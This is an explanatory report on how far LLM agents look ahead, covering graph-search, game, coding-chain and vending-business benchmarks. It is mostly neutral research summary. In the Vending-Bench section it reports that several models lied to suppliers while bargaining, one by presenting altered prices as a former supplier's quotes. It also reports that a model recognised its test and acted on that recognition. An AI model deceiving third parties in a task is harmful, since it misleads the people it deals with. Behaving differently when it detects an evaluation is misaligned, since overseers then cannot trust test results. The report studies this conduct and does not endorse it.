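The running-sum task required thousands of steps but no decisions. Wang and colleagues instead used short tasks in which the difficulty is choosing where to go. They kept the language model the same and changed only how far the agent looked ahead before each step.

### Choosing a path through a graph

The agent answers questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network in which people, places and works are points and the relations between them are links. It starts at a point the question mentions and follows one link at a time. Each question comes with a part of the graph that always contains a route to the answer, so the agent's failures aren't due to missing facts.

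In an invented example, an agent must find the country where a firm's founder was born, starting at the firm in a graph. The link "country of registration" leads to Ireland, where the graph ends. The link "key people" leads to the founder, whose "country of birth" link leads to Kenya. If the agent scores links by how well they match the question, "country of registration" gets 0.7, because it mentions a country, and "key people" gets 0.4. An agent that considers only the next step goes to Ireland, which looks like an answer because it is a country. An agent that first checks where each link leads next will find that only "key people" can lead to a birthplace.

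Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a link. Single-step choice takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total of immediate scores. Their lookahead method simulates two steps from each link and compares the total scores. FLARE, the method they propose, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps. A language model scores each simulated route as a whole, and FLARE uses those scores to choose the first link. It follows only that link before planning again.

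| Method | Accuracy, CWQ | Accuracy, WebQSP | Accuracy, GrailQA | Fell into a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over four models and two agent designs. Questions in WebQSP usually need one or two links, and those in CWQ typically need two to four. Within both sets, the accuracy of single-step choice drops steeply as the number of required links rises. Beam search helps only a little, and its benefit soon fades, while accuracy with lookahead declines more slowly. We would expect this if foresight matters more in longer tasks. However, FLARE's gain over single-step choice is nearly the same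 on both sets, at 12.0 points on CWQ and 11.7 on WebQSP. The sets differ in more than length, but looking ahead evidently helps even on questions that need few links.

A link is a trap if it has one of the highest immediate scores but makes the answer unreachable, or much further away than another link would. Beam search fell into traps more often than single-step choice. It keeps only eight routes, so when nine wrong links score higher than the right one, it drops the right one immediately. Beam search still answered more questions correctly, apparently because it recovered more often.

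The researchers then chose the first link for the agent. All the methods did equally well when that link was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. The failures follow largely from the definition, since many traps cut the agent off from the answer. The equal success is more informative, because it means nearly all of lookahead's advantage came from the first choice. But the agent had at most four links to follow, so a good start left little to decide. In a 500-step project, the decisive choice might come at step 20 or step 300, and fixing the first action would reveal very little.

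Wang and colleagues also prove that a small amount of lookahead can fall short. Suppose an agent looks k steps ahead, and every good choice pays off exactly k + 1 steps later. The agent can't tell good choices from bad ones, and over a task of H steps it can miss

⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

rewards. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With 500 steps and a search four steps deep, that is 99 missed rewards. This is a worst case built for the proof, and it says nothing about how often real tasks look like this. But it does suggest that in long work, a good estimate of what lies beyond the search may matter more than one or two extra steps of depth.

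Training may supply such estimates. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a step-by-step agent completed 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a search procedure. It may have learned to compare possible futures in its reasoning, or good habits for household chores. Either way, most of the extra computation happens once, during training, instead of at every step.

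The graph experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which don't reason at length before they answer. Models that do reason at length might look ahead without any extra components.

### Search trees in written reasoning

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning that language models write while playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four pieces in a row wins. The researchers chose this game because it is probably rarer in training data than chess, so models can rely less on memory.

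Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. That left 9,696 reasoning traces, one for each turn. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of every move considered, every reply considered to that move, and so on. A person did the same for 140 turns and got the same maximum depth as GPT-5 in 98.6% of them and the same entire tree in 75%.

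Each model's maximum search depth averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Models that searched more won more often, but the benefit came from considering more first moves. Once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves, depth no longer predicted the win rate.

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees to choose moves. In an invented example, move A leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply cuts that to −10. Move B leads to a position worth 2, which the best reply cuts to 1. A player who carries the later values back up the tree chooses B, while a short-sighted player, who judges each move only by the position right after it, chooses A. The researchers fitted both rules to the models' actual moves, using the same formula to value positions, and the short-sighted rule predicted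 better for every model. When the rules disagreed and one of them matched the model's move, the short-sighted rule was correct 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

The researchers also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns, so the written reasoning did affect the choice. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper paragraphs as well lowered that by at most 2.1 percentage points, and editing the discussion of a rejected move changed a similar number of decisions.

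The editing test could miss the influence of deep search, though. A paragraph concluding that the corner wins whatever the opponent replies would remain after the deeper analysis was removed, because it names only the first move, yet it states the result of that analysis. The fitted rules don't have this weakness and support the same finding, so the finding is probably right for these models in this game.

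By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) estimated that people playing the same game look four to six plies ahead, and further as they gain expertise. They inferred this depth from the moves people made, whereas Chen and colleagues read it from written text, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

It can be sensible for a model to ignore its deeper analysis if that analysis is unreliable. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that over 47% of models' planning steps in a small poker game were unsupported, because the model later reversed an assumption, for example about the opponent's hand. Chen, Li and colleagues list unreliable predictions among several possible reasons for the short-sightedness they found. They also caution that they studied only one game, and the models they could analyse have since had stronger successors.

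### Plans written in advance and plans carried out

Many commercial agents write a plan before they start. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. One version of the agent wrote out every tool call before making the first, and wrote a new plan only when a call failed. The other chose one call at a time after reading the previous result. Both answered questions that required several lookups in a database or Wikipedia.

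The two versions were about equally accurate in most settings. On one set of database questions, GPT-5 mini scored 90.1% with full plans and 91.2% step by step. But Gemini 3 Flash did much better with full plans on GrailQA (84.5% against 69.1%), partly because the step-by-step version often repeated a failed call unchanged, and Qwen3-235B did better step by step on the Wikipedia questions (61.5% against 51.7%). Questions with longer chains of lookups were harder for both versions, and in most settings equally so.

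Full plans typically used a third to a half of the tokens that step-by-step agents used. Most of the saving is in input tokens, because a step-by-step agent resends its instructions and tool descriptions with every call. Providers may charge much less for this repeated text. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lists its price for Claude Opus 5.5 as a twentieth of the normal input price, so the saving in money could be much smaller than the saving in tokens.

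Wang and colleagues found that looking ahead helped considerably on WebQSP and GrailQA, two of the question sets that Otani and colleagues also used. The results are compatible because an agent can write a full plan without looking ahead. Otani and colleagues' agent writes its plan from the question alone, and it doesn't have to compare alternatives or simulate what each call would return.

The survey *The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, interprets the study as a challenge to replanning after every step. It adds that nobody has yet cleanly tested whether full plans work best in predictable settings and step-by-step planning in uncertain ones. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and expect step-by-step planning to keep its advantage where an agent has to explore.

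An agent may also write a plan and then do something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* gave three models' plans to an ordinary step-by-step agent and checked whether it carried out all the steps in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. It did so in 12% to 25% of runs on software repairs and in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena, a set of website tasks. Longer plans were followed less often. On Mind2Web, another set of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of plans with up to three steps but only 10% of plans with eight to ten. If each step had the same 90% chance of being carried out, which roughly fits the short plans, about 39% of nine-step plans would have been followed.

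These figures show that a long written plan is poor evidence of what an agent will do. They don't measure failure, because leaving a plan can be the right response to a surprise.

When software enforced the declared kind of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. These gains may not come from foresight. The best method on ALFWorld, called search, writes several plans, carries out each one separately and has a judge pick the best result. This amounts to making several attempts and seeing what happens. The best method on software repairs split the task into parts and gave them to separate workers, so much of the improvement probably came from the harness. For every combination of model and benchmark, models that chose the kind of plan themselves did worse than when the best single kind was applied to every task.

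### Words chosen before they are written

A model could also look ahead without writing anything down. Language models produce text one token at a time, but the internal state behind one token might already reflect words that come later. In the best-known example, published in 2025, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was similar to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Haiku internally represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before it reached the end of the second line, rather than improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

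Finding the rhyme in a model's internal state doesn't prove that the model uses it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies a stricter test. Researchers copy the internal state from a run that was heading for a different rhyme into the same place in the current run. If the model then writes towards the other rhyme, the state at that place was helping to steer the line. If nothing changes, the model wasn't relying on the rhyme information there, even though it was present.

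This kind of planning seems to be common. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Few people would use the smallest of these for week-long projects, so the planning probably comes from learning to predict text rather than from demand for long-running agents.

The rhyme experiments show planning only over a very short range. A typical second line, "and hoped that dawn would end the night", has eight words, while an agent that edits a file may write hundreds in a single action. The experiments show that a model can prepare the end of a sentence even though it writes one token at a time, but they are not evidence that it foresees the effects of a design decision 300 steps later.

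### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a test made of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, over a series of increasingly hard levels. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so unnecessary actions lower it. Nobody pays an agent to play these games, so they are a useful check on whether planning has improved outside the work that companies sell.

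Scores rose very fast. Lehmann and colleagues collected the official results on 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish, all obtained with the same minimal harness.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release in March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best by 22 November 2026) | 81.2% |

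Scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% on the same games in a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% in the minimal harness and 88.5% in Tycho, Lehmann and colleagues' system.

Tycho can give a model real lookahead. The model writes a small program that simulates the game and checks it against everything that has happened so far, and a search procedure then tries out sequences of actions in the simulation. In one level, the search examined 189 positions and returned a route of 13 actions, which the agent followed to the end. In another, it examined all 6,888 reachable positions and found no solution. The agent concluded that it had misunderstood how one of the pieces moved, corrected the simulation and finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of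 132. These searches go far deeper than anything in the four-in-a-row reasoning, but an ordinary program does the searching, while the model writes a simulation accurate enough to search.

Looking ahead accurately doesn't help a model that is pursuing the wrong goal. In one game, Opus 4.8 had a program that correctly predicted how the pieces moved, but the model had never seen a level completed and could only guess what counted as winning. It made long plans for one wrong goal after another and took 314 actions without finishing a level.

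Lehmann and colleagues also ran Tycho without the game-imitating program. Opus 4.8 still scored about 79%, so most of its improvement over the minimal harness came from other features, probably its records of past play and its tools. By November, four newer models averaged at least 98.7% on the public games with or without the program. For GPT-6.2 Sol, playing all 25 games cost $26 without the program. When the model could build one but didn't have to, it took about 4% fewer actions and the cost rose to $35. Having the harness repair the program after every wrong prediction reduced actions by about as much and cost $164.

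For the Claude models, which didn't build such programs unprompted, automatic repair reduced the number of actions by 6% to 14% but roughly tripled the cost. A buyer would pay that much only if each action were expensive or hard to undo. The results for GPT-6.2 Sol fit the earlier point about the data store that lookahead costs much less when the agent uses it selectively.

So did planning improve on tasks that nobody buys? Performance certainly did, but planning was probably not the main obstacle. When the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 recorded games by earlier models, it found three common failures. Models noticed a local effect without grasping the general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished a level without learning anything they could use in the next. All three are failures to understand the game, which come before any planning. Two systems that both scored 100%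 on the public games also differed widely in how closely they followed the search procedure's plans. About 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions matched such a plan and only 18% of Opus 5's, yet Opus 5 needed fewer actions. (These counts leave out any search code that the models wrote for themselves.)

The test is also not isolated from commercial pressure. Working out rules from evidence, then writing, testing and correcting a program, is very close to what coding agents do for customers, so training for software work could have raised these scores as a side effect. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), predicted that better harnesses would be economically valuable and that the most general ideas would end up inside the companies' own models. Developers may also have trained on puzzles of this kind because a high score attracts attention. The newest models came out after the public games, and Lehmann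 and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen those games, though that wouldn't explain the rise in scores on the unpublished games.

### How close these tasks are to paid work

Looking ahead is easier in games and graphs than in most paid work. In the graph questions, the agent can find out where each link leads before choosing one, and in four-in-a-row, the rules determine every position that can follow. A software agent deciding how to divide records among machines has to predict traffic, hardware limits and future requests, and each prediction may be wrong. The gains that Wang and colleagues measured may therefore be larger than an agent would get from the same amount of simulation in paid work.

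In other ways the experiments may understate the value of foresight. The graph questions end after a few links, so a bad choice can't waste a week of work. Their traps were also chosen for study, so we can't infer from them how many decisions in an ordinary project are traps.

Mistakes also have different consequences in games. A piece placed on the board stays there, and ARC-AGI-3 counts every action, whereas a coding agent can usually undo an edit and try again. Paid work is seldom as unfamiliar as these puzzles are meant to be, so a model can more often rely on its training data.

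Tycho's method probably carries over best. In hour 2, an agent with a sample of the customer's traffic could write a short program that replays it against five ways of dividing the records, and see within minutes that one machine would be overloaded. This is lookahead, it uses skills that coding agents already have, and it takes little time compared with thirty hours of rebuilding. It works because a program can calculate the load. The agent would still have to rely on its own judgement or the customer's for things a program can't calculate, such as whether the customer will expand abroad next year.

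## How often early choices decide the outcome of long work

An agent can get one important decision right by replaying traffic against five designs. The value of this to a customer depends on how many such decisions a long job contains. In March 2026, Cotra argued that the amount of planning each agent must do may stop growing once jobs are long enough, because very long work is easier to divide.

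### Do long projects divide into short ones?

The argument starts with a typical one-hour task, debugging one failing test, which two people could hardly share because each action depends on everything found so far. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting each other, so whoever writes the game's rules soon needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide. One person can build a shop's checkout while another builds the inventory panel, and a document explaining how the pieces fit together becomes worth writing. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture might be an exception.

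In its extreme form, the argument implies that no single agent needs to be able to handle more than perhaps 80 hours of work. Manager agents would divide the project, worker agents would each build a piece, and with good records no agent would need to understand the whole. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could then make progress on projects of any size.

This limits task length but not planning depth. The 40-hour data store job is well within the limit, yet it contains a choice whose harm appears 33 hours later. The managers' decisions may also need more foresight than any of the workers', because a badly placed boundary between two pieces of work may cause no trouble until somebody joins them.

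Cotra doubts the extreme form for a related reason. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole might itself take two months. That is about 350 hours at 40 hours a week, more than four times the supposed limit. That planning is probably hard to divide too, since nobody can decide where the checkout ends and the inventory begins without understanding both. Cotra still expects division to work for a surprisingly large class of software, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than human teams do.

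One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a project's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it. If one person needs six months and a large team needs three weeks, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order can't take much more than three weeks. METR's suite can't show how common such projects are, because METR leaves out work that is trivial to split, but studies of how people organise complex work give some idea.

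### How people divide and design

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of divisible work in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when they put it down. The first builds each watch as a single assembly. The second builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, the first finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while the second finishes about 90% of attempts at a ten-part unit. The first therefore takes thousands of times as long per watch. The second is faster because the design limits how much work an interruption can destroy, not because the second watchmaker looks further ahead during assembly.

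Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable: the components within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact only weakly with each other. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate. An engineer working on the checkout may need to know that the inventory panel can report whether an item is in stock, but not how it does so. Where software has this structure, an agent can work on one part without foreseeing what happens in the rest. The way the data store divides its records is an exception, because every other part relies on it.

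The watchmaker starts with a good division of the work, but someone has to find that division. In *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979), Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth asked people to think aloud while planning a day of errands in an imaginary town. The participants seldom settled the overall order before the details. Someone might notice that two shops were close together, build part of a route around them, and only then reconsider which errands were worth doing. The researchers called this opportunistic planning.

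In *Designing the Design Process* (1990), Guindon found something similar among professional software designers working out the control logic for a building's lifts. The designers moved back and forth between the overall structure and small details, and a detail often revealed a requirement missing from the written problem. Guindon considered this a sensible response to incomplete requirements, not a lapse of discipline. Ball and Ormerod partly disagreed in *Structured and Opportunistic Processing in Design* (1995), arguing that expert design is mostly top-down and that much of what looks opportunistic comes from designers exploring some branches in depth before others.

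Designers do still look ahead. They may work through one lift request in detail, for example, to see whether the overall scheme can handle it before they commit to it. But these checks seem to be short. In an earlier study of the same lift problem, Guindon, Krasner and Curtis (1987) reported that designers had trouble mentally simulating many steps and returning to problems they had postponed. Human professionals evidently build large systems without reliably simulating long sequences in their heads. They use notes, diagrams and prototypes, which agents can use too.

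These studies are good evidence of how people plan. But they cover only a handful of designers, who worked for a few hours and never had to deal with the consequences of their designs, so the studies are poor evidence of how much harm planning mistakes cause.

### What early mistakes cost

Practitioners tend to think early mistakes are expensive. In their *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, though closer to five times as much for small, noncritical systems. They estimated that projects spend 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, and that about 80% of that rework comes from 20% of the defects. They named designing only for the normal case as one major source of avoidable rework, because the software later breaks on an unusual case, as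 in the data store job.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined later data, from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014, and found no evidence that issues generally become harder to resolve the longer they wait. The project teams followed an unusually disciplined process, which may have caught the worst mistakes early. Most issues are also very different from architectural choices, so an average over all issues could hide a few that became much harder to resolve.

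For *Measure It? Manage It? Ignore It?* (2015), Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues surveyed 1,831 people, mainly engineers and architects at three large organisations. The respondents saw architectural decisions as the most important source of technical debt, the extra work that past shortcuts cause later. This is opinion, and people may remember architectural trouble better than a hundred small bugs. But the respondents had maintained the same systems for years, and no benchmark of AI agents can match that experience.

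A typical early mistake may do little harm, but a few serious ones can decide the outcome. Suppose, in an invented example, that a project contains three decisions that can each ruin it. An agent that gets each one right half the time will get all three right in 12.5% of projects, while an agent that gets each right 80% of the time will do so in 51%. If mistakes in the other 2,000 steps are easy to correct, those three decisions account for most of the difference between the two agents.

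### Agents that build on their own code

Newer benchmarks make agents build on their own earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes the largest, which turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent gets one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and continues from the code it left behind. Hidden tests grade every request, but the agent never sees the results.

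Ten models completed about 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7% of chains. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test, even if something broke along the way. The average was 39% on a stricter measure, which requires every request to succeed right away and nothing to break later. The chain formula predicts 36% for 20 independent steps at 95% each, so bad early design can explain little of the failure on the stricter measure.

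Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of design more directly. They gave models the same request on two versions of a project, one built by its human developers and the other by the model itself, which retried until every earlier request passed its tests. On average, the success rate was only about one percentage point lower on the model's own code, whereas short-sighted design should have made it much lower. Even one point matters over 20 requests, because a model that succeeds on 94% of requests would complete the whole chain 29% of the time, compared with 36% at 95%. But for most models the gap could easily be due to chance.

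Undetected mistakes did much more damage. After an agent failed a request without noticing, the failure rate on the next request rose by 18 percentage points on average. This was partly because later requests were harder, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 points less often on the developers' code. The agents' own review helped little, because models asked to judge finished code were right only 53% of the time. Telling the agent once that verification had failed and giving it one attempt at repair raised chain completion from 51% to 59%.

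For nine of the ten models, the most common fault was breaking something the request hadn't mentioned. To avoid this, an agent has to work out how an edit will affect the rest of the code. That is a kind of lookahead, but it covers only the next step, and a good set of tests can replace it.

One large gap in the comparison is that every chain starts from a project that people had already designed, so the agents inherit its basic structure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to earlier benchmarks built from project histories, and has agents start from an empty folder. Its 36 problems each grow over three to eight stages, with 196 stages in all, and the instructions describe what the program must do but not how to organise it. In one problem, agents build a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds two more programming languages, the third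 adds searching by code structure, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every function has to rewrite much of its program at the second stage and again at the fifth.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests at 14.8% of stages. It passed the tests for the newest feature at 28.1% of stages and the basic tests at 66.8%, so many of its failures involved unusual inputs and error handling, which look more like incomplete steps than bad architecture. Across models, though, the share of stages that passed the basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. Poor early design would cause such a fall, but later features may also just be harder.

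The code itself did get worse. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions with many branches. This share averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for 473 human-written projects, and it rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects. The human projects are a loose baseline, since their developers weren't solving the same problems. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, adding nearly identical branches each time. The agent repeatedly made the locally convenient choice, which is short-sighted, but it wasn't stuck with one bad early decision, because it could have reorganised the function at any stage.

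The researchers also told some agents to write a plan before coding. GPT-5.5's code became much less tangled, with the measure falling from 0.49 to 0.29, but the model passed 16 of the 196 stages instead of 29. Tidier code evidently didn't help within so few stages, though it might have helped after 50. The plans covered only the current requirements because the agents couldn't see the later ones.

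*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models completed fewer of its 61 tasks when they got all the requirements at the start (40.3%) than when the same requirements arrived in stages (51.6%). They completed 64.1% when a simulated user also reported failures. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern, completing 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1% in the three conditions. Seeing the later requirements early should have helped if foresight matters and the agents could use it.

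So knowing what was coming helped these agents less than working in smaller pieces. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each new request also gave the agent another round of work in which to notice old mistakes. But customers can also hand over work in pieces, and that seems an easy substitute for an agent that plans the whole job well.

Feng and colleagues also sorted the 147 later requirements. Of these, 42 followed a direction that the earlier requests supported, while 85 depended on something the user hadn't yet said or discovered. An agent couldn't have inferred those 85 by looking further ahead. It could only have chosen a design that was easy to change, which takes some general sense of how software tends to grow.

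### Businesses that run for a simulated year

In a business, the consequences of a choice can appear later whether or not anyone tests for them. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. The agents' early failures had little to do with long-range planning. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model lost track of events and believed that its orders had arrived before they had. Unable to stock the machine, it searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. Waiting for the delivery would have solved the problem.

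Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and restocks the vending machine. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat it, and deliveries may come late. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The best models now get through the year without collapsing. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. According to Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Andon Labs calculated that figure without having a person play through the year, but it suggests that the best model makes about a quarter of what a strong strategy could.

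Andon Labs reports that the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Neither trait obviously requires deep planning. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models also lied to suppliers while bargaining. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices. A real firm could lose its suppliers months after telling lies like this, but the final balance doesn't show whether the model considered that.

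Among the five models for which both scores are available, the leaders in vending are not the leaders in Cuadron and Gupta's chains. We would expect the same models to lead in both if long work depended mainly on deep planning.

| Model | Chains of 20 coding requests completed | Balance after a year of vending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | $11,182 |
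| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | $15,515 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | $8,164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | $9,619 |

Suspicion can also hurt a model's results. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on a test it recognised. The model remembered details from the paper about the test and mistook a supplier's closure for a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A model that expects suppliers to cheat could choose small orders by planning ahead, even though giving up later savings to avoid a present risk may look short-sighted.

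A larger simulation allows a comparison with a simple strategy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 days, with 40,000 yuan to start. All the machines share a warehouse, orders normally take three days to reach it, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues also wrote a fixed set of rules that does the same job. It estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks each machine weekly, and sets stock levels with a standard formula from inventory theory. The formula says to hold enough stock that the chance of meeting demand equals

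c_u / (c_u + c_o)

where c_u is the profit lost when a customer finds the shelf empty and c_o is the cost of a unit left over. If an invented snack earns 3 yuan when it sells and loses 1 yuan when it doesn't, the machine should hold enough to meet demand 75% of the time.

| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Stock lost to expiry or disposal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 0.17% |
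| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% |

The rules beat four of the five models without comparing any sequences of future actions. Because deliveries take three days and visits are weekly, the rules need a forecast of only about ten days, which the formula turns into an order. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' video games, this is a long task in which a decent estimate of the near future is enough to do fairly well. Lookahead could still help, since GPT-6.1 Sol finished well ahead of the rules. But its advantages over the other four models were better product choices and well-filled shelves, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how far ahead it planned.

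Most of the recorded mistakes are about the present. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although one of those products hadn't sold at all in that time and the warehouse already held more than 2,000 units of it. In another Kimi K3 run, the simulator rejected all 49 restocking instructions in a batch on day 170 because the warehouse held plenty of goods but too few of the ones the model tried to move. GLM-5.3-Flash issued four impossible instructions on day 163, corrected itself, and issued the same four again on day 168. Perhaps the clearest lapse of foresight came when DeepSeek visited a campus machine on two consecutive days, the second time to add four units, although the machine had earned only about 5 yuan in between. Looking a day or two ahead would have saved a visit fee. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations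 and don't say how common each kind is.

Customers would have reason to pay for the better agent here. Judging from Shi and colleagues' figures, a GPT-6.1 Sol run costs very roughly $240 in model fees and a DeepSeek run about $3, but the GPT run ends with 175,000 yuan more. But they would be paying for better management, and planning depth might be only a small part of that.

Real businesses should test foresight better if they run long enough. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each invented and ran five businesses with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000 and got no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses lost the least, $89 on average, and made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's five made 11 sales and lost $203 on average.

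A business that never opened would have ranked above all of them. Spending on advertising and a new website earns back almost nothing within 77 hours, so businesses that invest less tend to rank higher. A customer's three-day trial of an agent could have the same effect, since anything the agent does to improve next month's results would count against it.

### Sorting paid work

Maintaining existing software is the clearest case of work that agents can do in short steps, with correction along the way. Cuadron and Gupta's comparison covers thousands of requests and separates the quality of the agents' earlier work from its mistakes, and it suggests that deeper planning could help only a little. This result applies to Python projects, many of them small, whose structure people had already chosen. Short steps are probably also enough for adding features to an established product, as long as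 someone checks each feature before work on the next begins.

Running a stocked operation such as a shop or a warehouse seems to require accurate records and forecasts covering a week or two. The evidence for this comes entirely from simulations involving vending machines. Long contracts or expensive equipment would tie a business owner to early choices for much longer.

Building new systems that have to grow for years is the work most likely to benefit from lookahead, though probably only at a few decisions. The evidence comes from practitioners' experience and a benchmark that doesn't separate the effect of bad design from that of harder requirements. In a better experiment, an experienced engineer who has seen every stage of a problem would write the first version. Some agents would then continue from that version and others from their own. If the engineer's version made little difference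 by the eighth stage, the case for foresight in software would be much weaker.

Whether early choices decide the outcome of reports, data analysis and research is still mostly guesswork. None of these benchmarks includes a task in which an agent chooses a dataset and learns five weeks later that it was the wrong one.

Even a firm sorting of jobs by whether they need lookahead would change if tests became easier and came earlier, because jobs like the data store would no longer need it.

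## Where planning happens in deployed long-running agents

When an agent tests earlier and takes smaller steps, the software around the model is often the reason. Two guides published in November 2026 explain how that software keeps a job going for weeks, and their examples are detailed enough to trace who makes each decision.

### One order, from shortage to delivery

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. When supplies of a part drop below the safety stock (a reserve against late deliveries and sudden demand), the agent asks suppliers for quotes and chooses one. Once the procurement manager approves the price, the agent sends the order and tracks it until delivery. If the manager takes two days to answer and the goods take three weeks to arrive, the job lasts 23 days, but the agent works only in short bursts.

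People settle most of a purchasing agent's plan before it starts. They decide which parts to stock and how low the reserve may fall, and the order of the steps follows from how purchasing works. The agent's main choice with delayed consequences is the supplier, because the cheapest one may deliver late and stop a production line three weeks later. The agent would be using lookahead if it predicted the likely results of accepting each quote, but a rule that excludes suppliers with a history of late deliveries would prevent most of the same delays.

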